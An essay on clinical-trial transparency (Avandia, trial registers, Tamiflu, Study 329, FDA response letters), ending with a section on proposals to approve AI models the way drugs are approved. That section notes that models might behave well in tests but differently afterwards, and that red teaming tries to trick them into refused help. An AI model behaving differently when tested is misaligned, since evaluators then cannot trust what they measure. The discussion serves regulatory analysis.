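GSK pointed to RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients designed to measure heart risks. Its final results, in 2009, showed almost equal numbers of deaths and hospital admissions from heart and circulatory disease, 321 on Avandia and 323 on older drugs. But doctors and patients in RECORD knew which drugs each patient was taking, and an FDA reviewer who read the case records thought staff had mishandled some of them in Avandia's favour. In September 2010 the FDA restricted Avandia to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs, and European regulators suspended it.

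The FDA then had GSK pay researchers at Duke University to recheck the data from RECORD. Their results were much the same as the original trial's. The agency lifted most of its restrictions in November 2013 and the rest in 2015, by which time few patients still took the drug.

The reversal did not prove Nissen and Wolski wrong, because RECORD's original results for heart attacks alone were consistent with anything from 20% fewer on Avandia to 63% more. That range includes both no effect and their figure of 43% more. The register let two outsiders raise a serious question without suing anyone, but the many small trials they used had been designed for another purpose and could not answer it. From 2008 the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs for evidence that could rule out a large increase in heart risk.

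### Do registered trials succeed less often?

If researchers used to pick their best outcome after seeing the data, fewer trials should succeed once researchers have to name their main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for such a change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

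Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to make those the main outcomes, the success rate might have stayed about the same.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Industry had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should, if anything, have produced more successes. Unpublished failures are an unlikely cause, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running the trials.

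The outcomes that trials measured also changed, but this doesn't explain the drop. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to shift than deaths or heart attacks. Among trials whose main outcome was death, a heart attack or a similar event, the paper's tables still show a drop, from about seven successes in 14 trials before 2000 to one in 21 afterwards.

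Those seven early successes are also a reason for caution about crediting registration with the fall. Three were on deaths from any cause, an outcome researchers would have had little room to choose after seeing the results. Some came from treatments that became standard, such as drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure. Researchers may have tested the best ideas first. Because registration began at the same date for every trial, the study can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say they have not shown a cause. Registration probably explains some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but the drop is too large to credit to registration alone.

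### Switched outcomes and the journals

A register exposes a switched outcome only if somebody compares the entry with the published article. Ben Goldacre, a doctor and researcher at the University of Oxford, led a team that did this for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. The team checked each article against the trial's protocol or, if no protocol was available, its register entry. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for 67 trials.

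The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. At least one discrepancy appeared in 58 trials (87%), but this figure overstates the problem because one missing secondary outcome was enough to count. It is more worrying that 13 trials (19%) left out a planned main outcome altogether.

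The team also did not judge whether the switches made the treatment look better. An earlier review that they cite found eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
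| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter. The *New England Journal* told the team that its editors used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if the main findings stayed the same. All five journals had endorsed a guideline that lets researchers change outcomes as long as they say so and explain why.

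The *New England Journal* has a partial defence, because its articles correctly reported 96% of main outcomes, the best record of the five. Its editors may have thought the letters trivial. But readers can't judge whether a change is trivial if they don't know about it. The changes could be found by checking the register, but the journals' editors, who were best placed to act on them, mostly declined to.

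### Late and missing results

Goldacre's group also tracked whether sponsors obeyed the results law. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had submitted results for 41% of them on time and 64% at any point, and compliance was not improving. They estimated that sponsors had reported half of the trials by about two months after the deadline. The larger problem was that sponsors had submitted no results for the other 36%.

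The odds that a drug or device company had complied were about three times as high as for a university or hospital, and sponsors with many trials complied much more often than those with few. Companies caused the scandals that led to the law, but large companies have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines. At seven California universities, researchers had posted results on the register for only 46% of 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Journals had published 69% of these trials, and the law did not cover all of them.

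### The FDA's notices

The FDA starts with a "pre-notice", which gives a sponsor 30 days to act. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency can send a formal notice of noncompliance. After another 30 days it can seek a fine for each day the results stay missing. The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 a day, which adjustments for inflation have raised to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*. A year's delay could cost about $5.5 million, which a company protecting $1 billion a year in sales could easily afford, though it would hurt a university.

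The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that the agency had sent 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices by April 2026. In July 2026, the table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed no fines, but it listed a response letter in six of the eight cases, each within ten months, so formal notices seem to get sponsors' attention.

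One slow case involves Diclegis, a morning sickness drug with the same ingredients as Bendectin. Its maker, Duchesnay, tested it in 128 pregnant girls aged 12 to 17. In June 2018, the blog post *Unreported clinical trial of the week* (DeVito, Persaud and Goldacre, 2018) named the trial as overdue. The company began entering results in 2022 but never finished, according to the pre-notice that the FDA sent in March 2026, almost eight years after the blog post. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent the letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October. Duchesnay's letter was probably about the same trial.

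On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers with more than 3,000 trials between them that seemed to lack required results or had not cleared a quality check. The FDA announced that its internal analysis found no results submitted for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law. An independent tracking tool put the share at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*, an article by TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial results to be public. The estimates differ partly because the law is so complicated that the FDA has to study each trial's file to be sure it applies. This also makes formal enforcement slow.

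Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, think most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or sponsors that no longer exist. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes lawyers who say some sponsors don't know they have to post results. All these lawyers have clients to defend, but big companies' better record fits their account. Forgetfulness can still bias the evidence, because people are more likely to forget a trial that failed.

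If most lapses are oversights, reminders should work well and fines should rarely be necessary. Critics told the *New York Times* that the messages might be mainly symbolic and that the FDA should start imposing fines. There is a good case for using both. Reminders cost almost nothing and would get results from sponsors that had forgotten to post them, leaving the FDA fewer files to examine when it pursues sponsors with something to hide.

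Europe's register already sends sponsors automatic reminders before and after each deadline, and in 2026 the European Medicines Agency began publishing the share of results that are missing. The latest figure was under 10%, according to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026). Earlier that year, an academic study had found that half of European trials were breaking the EU's new transparency law. An independent dashboard's figure also differs from the agency's, perhaps because the dashboard lacks data on which sponsors have extensions. European regulators don't seem to check what the posted documents contain. Some documents lack basic outcome data, so a sponsor can meet the deadline without revealing whether the drug worked.

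## From 2009: outsiders gain access to regulators' files and participants' data

A trial's results on a public register fill a few screens, while the sponsor's clinical study report on the same trial can run to thousands of pages. In 2009 a team of Cochrane reviewers found they couldn't check the main claims about an influenza drug without its clinical study reports, which took them four years to get.

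### Tamiflu

Governments bought oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, to prepare for an influenza pandemic. The United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before the 2009 H1N1 outbreak, and its health department expected the drug to save lives and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most of these hopes to a single 2003 article, supported by Roche, that pooled ten of the company's trials. Only two of the ten had appeared in full in a journal.

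The FDA had seen the same trials but concluded that they had not shown that Tamiflu prevents complications such as pneumonia. It required the label to say so, and in 2000 it cited Roche for claiming otherwise. Yet the health department, which includes the FDA, continued to claim that Tamiflu prevents complications.

The Cochrane team had also relied on the 2003 article. When a Japanese doctor pointed this out in 2009, the reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered it under a contract that would have kept all the data confidential and barred the reviewers from revealing that the contract existed, so they refused to sign. In December Roche promised in the *British Medical Journal* to release full study reports on the ten trials "within the coming days". It sent about 3,200 pages, without the trial protocols.

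Over the next year and a half Roche gave one reason after another for sending no more. It told the reviewers that they had all the detail they needed, that some of them weren't independent, and that assessing drugs was regulators' job. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA) didn't have the full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

In 2011 the reviewers got tens of thousands of pages from the EMA through a freedom-of-information request. They and the *British Medical Journal* kept pressing Roche for the full reports, which arrived in late 2013, according to MDedge's *New data question oseltamivir's influenza efficacy, safety*. The Cochrane review that followed, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), covered 46 trials of Tamiflu and a similar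 drug and drew on more than 160,000 pages.

The team's journal article, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), reports that adults who took Tamiflu began to feel better after 6.3 days instead of 7. The drug made no clear difference to hospital admissions. About one patient in 100 avoided pneumonia, but the trials had not confirmed the diagnosis with tests, and the benefit was not statistically significant in trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia. When healthy people took the drug as a precaution, about three in 100 avoided influenza symptoms, and about one in 100 had a psychiatric problem they would not otherwise have had. The second figure could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly three in 100.

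Within a year, Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015) replied in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, which analysed participant-level data from nine Roche trials with 4,328 adults. Roche paid for the work through a grant to a foundation, but neither had a role in the analysis, according to the paper's acknowledgements, which CEBM (2015) reproduces.

| Effect of Tamiflu in adults | Jefferson and colleagues | Dobson and colleagues |
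|---|---|---|
| Time until symptoms eased, all patients | 16.8 hours shorter | 17.8 hours shorter |
| Same, patients with confirmed influenza | – | 25.2 hours shorter |
| Admission to hospital | No clear difference, all patients | 0.6% against 1.7% on placebo, confirmed influenza |
| Chest complications | 1 fewer unconfirmed pneumonia per 100, all patients | 3.8 fewer per 100 needing antibiotics, confirmed influenza |
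| Extra patients with nausea | 3.7 per 100 | 3.7 per 100 |
| Extra patients who vomited | 4.6 per 100 | 4.7 per 100 |

The two teams agreed almost exactly on the harms and on how much sooner the average patient recovered. They disagreed mostly about whether to count every patient or only those with influenza, since the drug can't help the others. The trials diagnosed many patients by a rise in antibodies, and the Cochrane team suspected that Tamiflu itself reduces that rise. If so, some treated patients would wrongly count as uninfected, and the groups being compared would no longer be the ones that randomisation created. Doctors also often prescribe the drug before they know whether a patient has influenza. The NHS's *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* notes that the balance of benefit and harm gets worse as more uninfected people take it.

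The finding on hospital admissions rested on only about 30 admissions. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and found no clear reduction in admissions, even among patients with confirmed influenza. No trials have established whether Tamiflu saves the lives of severely ill patients. Observational studies suggest that it does, and *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* recommends it for patients in hospital on that basis. The stockpiles may therefore have been a reasonable gamble, but governments bought them believing that trials had already settled the question.

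### Study reports, datasets and requests

Journal articles about drugs other than Tamiflu also left out important details. A German agency that assesses drugs checked whether different sources gave complete information on 12 items that a reader needs to judge a trial, such as how randomisation worked and what the main endpoint was. Clinical study reports did so for 90% of the items, register entries for 51% and journal articles for 46%, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

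In Europe and Canada, anyone can now read many of these reports online. The EMA announced in 2010 that it would publish them after deciding on a drug, and it began to do so in 2016. It suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023, starting with medicines that contain a new active substance. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against two companies that had tried to stop the agency from releasing their reports. In Canada, Peter Doshi of the Tamiflu team sued the government after it demanded a confidentiality agreement in return for study reports, and he won in 2018. Canadian regulations from 2019 provide for publication after the regulator decides on a drug, even if it refuses approval.

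Published reports contain the company's methods, tables and descriptions of harms, with names and some other details blacked out. To redo the calculations, researchers generally need participant-level data. They usually apply for it through a platform such as YODA, which Yale University set up in 2011, or Vivli, a non-profit that opened in 2018 and lists thousands of trials from companies and universities. A researcher submits a plan, signs an agreement not to identify patients and typically works on the data in a secure online workspace. The weakness of this system is that listing a trial is largely voluntary, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to decline.

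In the United States, the FDA does not routinely publish study reports. It invited companies to join a pilot in 2018, but released reports on only one drug before ending the pilot in 2020. It posts its own reviews of the drugs it approves, but outsiders who want anything else must file a freedom-of-information request, which can take years. When researchers asked for the file on Pfizer's covid-19 vaccine in 2021, the FDA offered to release 500 pages a month. At that rate, releasing the estimated 329,000 pages would have taken 55 years. A judge ordered the agency to release 55,000 pages a month. Few requesters can afford to go to court, and the agency may still withhold what it considers confidential.

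### Reanalysing Study 329

The most detailed account of what outsiders can do with participant-level data comes from Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in depressed teenagers that a 2001 journal article presented as a success. In 2013 a group of researchers called on companies to publish their hidden trials and correct misleading articles, and warned that outsiders would do so if the companies didn't. GSK did not offer to correct the 2001 article, so Le Noury and colleagues set out to correct it themselves.

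The company's settlement with New York had already made its study report public. The team needed only that report to reanalyse whether the drug worked, and the team's figures matched the company's. The protocol called for a test of all three groups together, followed by comparisons between pairs of groups only if that test was significant. The test was not significant, and the company had gone straight to comparing pairs.

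Harms were much harder. Before a patient's complaint reached a table, a trial doctor wrote it on a case report form, someone copied it into a listing, and someone else replaced the doctor's words with a standard term from a coding dictionary. In the company's dictionary, the term for suicidal thoughts and acts was "emotional lability". The team recoded the harms using MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators now use, which stays closer to what the doctor wrote. They did this without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

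To check what had been copied from the case report forms, the team asked GSK for the forms themselves, about 77,000 pages. After long negotiations, GSK let them view the forms through a remote desktop, which the team called "the periscope". It showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team examined the forms of 93 of the 275 patients, which took about a thousand hours. They chose the patients who had left the trial early, plus eight others known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing. The team found 159 adverse events on the paroxetine patients' forms, and the company's listing included 136 of them.

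| | 2001 article | Company's report | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events, paroxetine / placebo | 265 / 207 | 338 / 277 | 481 / 330 |
| Suicidal or self-harming patients, paroxetine / placebo | 5 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 11 / 2 |

The article's totals were low partly because it listed only events that affected at least 5% of patients. This rule can hide a common problem if staff record it under several names. If 12% of patients become agitated, and staff record equal numbers of them as "agitated", "anxious" and "nervous", each term covers only 4% of patients and none is listed.

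The article also grouped psychiatric events under "nervous system" with headaches and dizziness, which are common on any tablet, and this hid part of the difference between paroxetine and placebo. The group had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than twice as many. Without the headaches and dizziness, the counts were 61 and 15, a fourfold difference, and neither comparison required anyone to falsify a record.

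The company's count of suicidal patients was a worrying hint of harm, and the new count is fairly strong evidence, though it depends on a few judgements. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the company's 7 to 1 about 7% of the time, and one as large as the new 11 to 2 about 2% of the time. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers could classify three of the cases differently. They also included events while patients were coming off the tablets, which the company had mostly assigned to a later phase of the trial. They published their working notes on each case so that others could disagree. They did not themselves test the harms for statistical significance, because they thought such tests had no valid interpretation in a trial designed to measure something else.

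Another weakness is that the team read a third of the paroxetine patients' forms but only a quarter of the placebo patients', which gave them more chances to find missing events on paroxetine. This doesn't affect the main totals in the table, which come from the company's listings for all patients.

Some of the researchers also had a stake in the result. David Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in cases over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse company documents on Study 329. Martin Keller and several of his co-authors on the 2001 article objected to the word "misreported" and argued that their methods were reasonable for the time. That defence is more convincing for the choice of outcomes than for recording suicide attempts under a term few doctors would recognise.

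### How often reanalysis changes the answer

Independent reanalyses of trial data are rare. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues, 2014) reports a search of the main database of medical journals for articles that reanalysed a trial's participant-level data to answer the original question. The search found 37 in more than three decades. Entirely independent researchers wrote only five of them, and the other 32 shared at least one author with the original article.

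Thirteen of the 37 reanalyses (35%) reached a different conclusion about whom to treat. John Ioannidis, the study's senior author, pointed out that a reanalysis that merely confirms the original is hard to publish (Conger 2014, *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*), so it would be wrong to infer that a third of published trials are unreliable. Nine of the 13 concluded that doctors should treat more patients, three that they should treat different patients, and one that they should treat fewer. Most of these reanalyses were by researchers revisiting their own trials with another statistical method or another definition of the outcome, so they are little guide to what hostile outsiders would find.

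The figure of five independent reanalyses is the more useful one. Opening the data achieves little if nobody has time to examine it, and few universities reward a researcher for spending two years reanalysing someone else's trial.

### Privacy and careless critics

In 2012, five European regulators, two of them at the EMA, set out the main objections in a reply to the Tamiflu team, *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues). The regulators agreed that trial data should not count as a commercial secret, but opposed simply putting everything online.

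They worried first about patients' privacy. Removing names may not be enough in a very rare disease, where a patient's age, country and date of treatment could identify them. They thought standards for anonymising data could address this risk, and the platforms also require a signed agreement and a secure workspace. Such protections can go too far, as the Study 329 team found, because a reviewer who can see only one page at a time will miss things.

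Eichler and colleagues also worried about the critics. Academics have careers to advance, and finding a new danger in a famous drug makes a better paper than finding none. Someone with the full dataset can also run analysis after analysis until one is statistically significant, just as a company can. Eichler and colleagues cited pooled analyses that later evidence had contradicted, and feared that health scares would lead patients to refuse vaccines or stop taking useful drugs. They wanted outsiders to file an analysis plan before receiving the data, and asked whether independent researchers would accept the inspections that companies undergo.

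This objection is a reason to analyse the data carefully, but a poor reason to keep them secret. A company accused on the basis of its own data can rerun the analysis and show the error, as the two Tamiflu teams did with each other's work. Le Noury and colleagues had GSK approve their analysis plan before they began, and posted their data afterwards. Critics who work from journal articles alone face no such checks, and their mistakes are harder to find.

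### Does American law allow disclosure?

The FDA has usually held that federal law forbids it to release companies' trial data. In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, Morten and Kapczynski (2021) argue that existing law lets the agency publish safety and effectiveness data as soon as it approves a drug, though it would have to revise its own regulations.

They propose making study reports public with few redactions and having researchers who want the most sensitive data sign an agreement. The FDA can't require such an agreement under the freedom-of-information law, because it can't attach conditions to what it releases. The most serious commercial objection is that a rival company could use the data to win approval abroad, but an agreement could prevent this. As for other secrets, Doshi and colleagues found nothing commercially sensitive in the lightly redacted Tamiflu reports they got from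 the EMA.

Companies could still sue. One federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, but a properly made regulation can supply that authority. Companies might also claim compensation for lost property. In 1984, in a case Monsanto brought over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company has no such claim if it knew when it submitted the data that the agency might disclose them. That ruling protects the FDA well for future applications, but less well for old ones, which companies submitted on the understanding that the data would stay secret. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a new rule would be riskier now than when Morten and Kapczynski wrote, and an act of Congress would be safer.

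Their best example of the benefit is muraglitazar, a diabetes drug that the FDA's advisers backed in 2005. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, who later analysed Avandia, then worked with a colleague to analyse the documents the FDA had posted for the advisers' meeting. They found that patients on muraglitazar had about twice the rate of deaths, heart attacks and strokes. The drug never reached the market. Outsiders caught the danger in time because the FDA had published the data before making its decision. With Vioxx and Avandia, outsiders got the data years after approval.

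### The letters of refusal

Until recently, the public knew least about the drugs that the FDA turned down. For decades the agency kept its complete response letters, which explain why it turned a drug down, secret unless it later approved the drug. Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) pointed out that the EMA has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug. If the FDA refused the migraine tablet because too many patients had fainted, the company could announce that the agency had "requested additional information", and nobody outside could contradict it.

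In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who could read the letters, measured how often this happened. They broke 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into 687 statements and looked for each one in the company's press release. Companies had mentioned 93 of them, or 14%, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Publishes Hundreds of Complete Response Letters* (2025). Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters.

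The 14% figure is a little unfair to companies, because a short announcement can't cover every point about packaging or paperwork. Omitting major points is harder to excuse. The FDA had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 of the letters, and companies disclosed only 19 of these requests. In seven letters, it had noted more deaths among patients on the drug. Only one company disclosed this, though people taking the same drug in other trials had an obvious interest in knowing.

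Lurie thought the FDA would probably have to change its regulations before it could publish the letters itself, according to RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*. Ten years later the agency began publishing them without changing its regulations. In July 2025 it released more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, all about drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters promptly. The second batch mattered more because those applications had not been approved, and the only accounts of them had come from the companies.

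The FDA kept the promise for about seven months. In April 2026 it stopped publishing the letters after the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned it, on behalf of an unnamed company, to involve companies more in the process and to black out everything confidential. The FDA confirmed the pause only in July, when Fierce Biotech (2026) asked about it, and within days it posted 14 more letters, going back to 23 April.

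The agency is also seeking a firmer legal basis for the policy. It has proposed a rule that would give the commissioner more power to release the letters and would end the presumption that even the existence of an application is confidential. In April it asked Congress for explicit authority to release them. Until the rule takes effect or Congress grants that authority, a commissioner can end publication as quickly as Martin Makary began it.

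*Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a plan for a lasting system from Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, and her co-authors. The FDA would commit to a deadline for publishing each letter. The company would first have a short period to mark, line by line, the passages it wanted removed and to justify each one, but the agency would decide, as the EMA does. Where redactions made a letter unreadable, the FDA would add a neutral summary. This would meet the petition's reasonable demand for a hearing without giving companies a veto. The deadline is the most important part, because companies that can't block a letter still benefit from delaying it.

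## From 2023: proposals to approve AI models the way drugs are approved

The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it works. No federal agency has that power over general-purpose AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies that build the most advanced ones, known as developers, decide for themselves when a model is ready for release.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted a new agency to license the most capable models, and that each model should have to pass specific tests before release. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes his testimony alongside similar proposals, which people often sum up as an "FDA for AI".

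### How developers test their own models

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The relevant ones here test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a dangerous virus or break into computers. For example, to find out whether a new model can hack into company networks, a developer's staff might build 50 practice networks, give the model a hacker's tools, and count how many networks it gets into. They may also try to trick the model into giving help it should refuse, which is one kind of "red teaming".

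Developers often set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they must add stronger safeguards or hold the model back. Here the threshold might be breaking into 25 of the 50 networks. When they release the model, developers usually publish a report, often called a system card, that describes the evaluations and safeguards.

The result depends heavily on how the developer runs the test. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of getting into a network on each try. With one try per network, it will get into about five of the 50, far below the threshold. With ten separate tries, its chance on each network rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and it will get into about 33, well above the threshold.

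So the developer, like a drug's sponsor, designs the test, runs it, describes the result and profits if the result is good. But a drug company needs its trial to show that the drug works, whereas a developer selling a model would mostly prefer its test to find no dangers. A careless evaluation therefore tends to help the developer, much as 400 invented patients with healthy livers helped Ketek. But developers don't always play down what they find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit security flaws in software, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

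### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

Daniel Carpenter, who had studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell, also at Harvard, examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The paper defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The veto makes companies test their drugs properly, because they can't sell them otherwise, and the test results allow the FDA to make a sensible decision. A company with more drugs on the way also wants to keep the regulator's trust.

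Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this kind of approval would work for AI yet. One problem is defining the product. Every tablet of a migraine drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients. But an AI model can change after approval, because its developer or a customer can train it further or connect it to software that lets it do more. Evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. The company that deploys a model may also know much less about it than the company that built it.

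A regulator could partly solve this by approving a model for stated uses and requiring a new review after big changes. That would not work for an "open" model, because its developer lets anyone download the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and nobody can keep track of what they all do with it.

Harms are harder to assess for advanced AI than for drugs. FDA reviewers know, for example, that drugs can damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and what it does to patients. With advanced AI, experts can list some possible disasters but can't put reliable probabilities on them, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial institutions went through before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models might also learn to behave well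 in tests but differently afterwards.

Drug regulators have faced unknown harms too. Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide before anyone had linked it to birth defects, because the company had not proved it was safe. But a developer can't prove that its model is free of dangers nobody can list. A regulator that insisted on such proof would approve nothing, so it would have to settle for a list of tests, and passing them would rule out only the dangers they cover.

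The risks of AI models also spread differently from those of drugs. A drug that fails its trials is not sold, but a model that fails its evaluations is still a computer file that someone could steal. The harm could also cross borders, and developers could move to countries with looser rules, so approval in one country would give limited protection. But training an advanced model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centres could probably notice if someone trained one without reporting it.

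Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval are enforcing the rules and the lack of established signs that a model could cause a catastrophe. They leave open requiring approval later, but would start with lighter rules, such as registering models and reporting on them, and use the experience to develop better tests. American drug regulation grew in much the same way, from a ban on false labels in 1906 to a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that Europe moved towards the stricter American standards for drugs, so differences between national rules need not lead countries to compete by weakening them.

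The weakness of this plan, which they acknowledge, is that the first disaster may be too big to learn from. Congress acted after Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed 105 people. Waiting for a similar accident with AI is reasonable only if the first serious one is likely to be about that size, and nobody knows whether it would be.

### Approval as a way to produce knowledge

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks the FDA's veto also helps by making companies find out things they would otherwise have no reason to study. Amy Kapczynski, who advised on the project and has argued that the FDA should publish companies' trial data, thinks people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to investigate.

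The FDA's review of older drugs after 1962 supports her, because companies had sold many of them for years without adequate evidence that they worked.

The AI Now Institute also argues that regulators should ask developers to show what a model is good for, as the 1962 law did for drugs. This is easier for a product with one purpose, such as software that reads X-rays, than for a model with thousands of uses. The institute accepts this and thinks FDA-style approval fits particular applications best. For the underlying models, it suggests learning from how governments regulate risks to the whole financial system.

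Approving AI models the way drugs are approved would take a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter. No government watches AI developers nearly as closely.

### A blueprint and its critics

The most detailed design for approving models comes from Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, who borrowed more from the way the US government certifies aircraft than from the FDA. It has four stages:

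1. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, its security measures and what it expects the model to be able to do.
2. While the regulator monitors the training, the two sides agree on a list of safety requirements, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
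4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions for release and the safeguards that must stay in place afterwards.

The approval process starts before training because a finished model can be stolen, or used inside the company, before anyone applies to release it. Agreeing on the experiments early also makes it harder for the developer to choose a flattering test after seeing the results.

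The blueprint does not resolve Carpenter and Ezell's main objection. Engineers know fairly well what makes aircraft crash, so they can write a useful list of requirements. Salvador counts writing such a list for AI, and finding reliable experiments to go with it, among the five main challenges. Two of the report's three urgent recommendations are to improve evaluations and to start working out what must be shown about a model before release. An approval agency set up before that work was done would have no good basis for vetoing a model.

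Many critics worry more about delay. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". The FDA takes about a year to review a standard application for an entirely new drug, and by then an AI model could be out of date. But trials account for most of the time it takes to get a drug approved and, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, most of the money. A phase 3 trial lasts one to four years, while many capability evaluations of AI models take days or weeks. Reviewing an AI model could therefore be much faster than reviewing a drug, though a fast review is also less likely to find a danger that nobody was looking for.

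Approval could also protect big companies from small ones. Microsoft lobbied for licensing, Altman asked for it, and AI Now calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles limit competition. Salvador answers that only a few models would need approval, because the most capable ones already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024. This is a good answer as long as dangerous models stay expensive. If better methods let a small company build one cheaply, the regulator would have to either lower the limit above which models need approval, which would burden small companies, or let some dangerous models through.

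### "Just like an FDA drug"

Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington. The Trump administration had mostly opposed regulating AI, but it began to consider reviewing models before release. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

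CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Testing models directly gives CAISI an advantage over the FDA, which rarely tests drugs on patients itself. But CAISI depends on developers' consent, and the announcement mentions no power to stop a release.

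The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went much further, telling an interviewer that the White House might issue an order under which developers would release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

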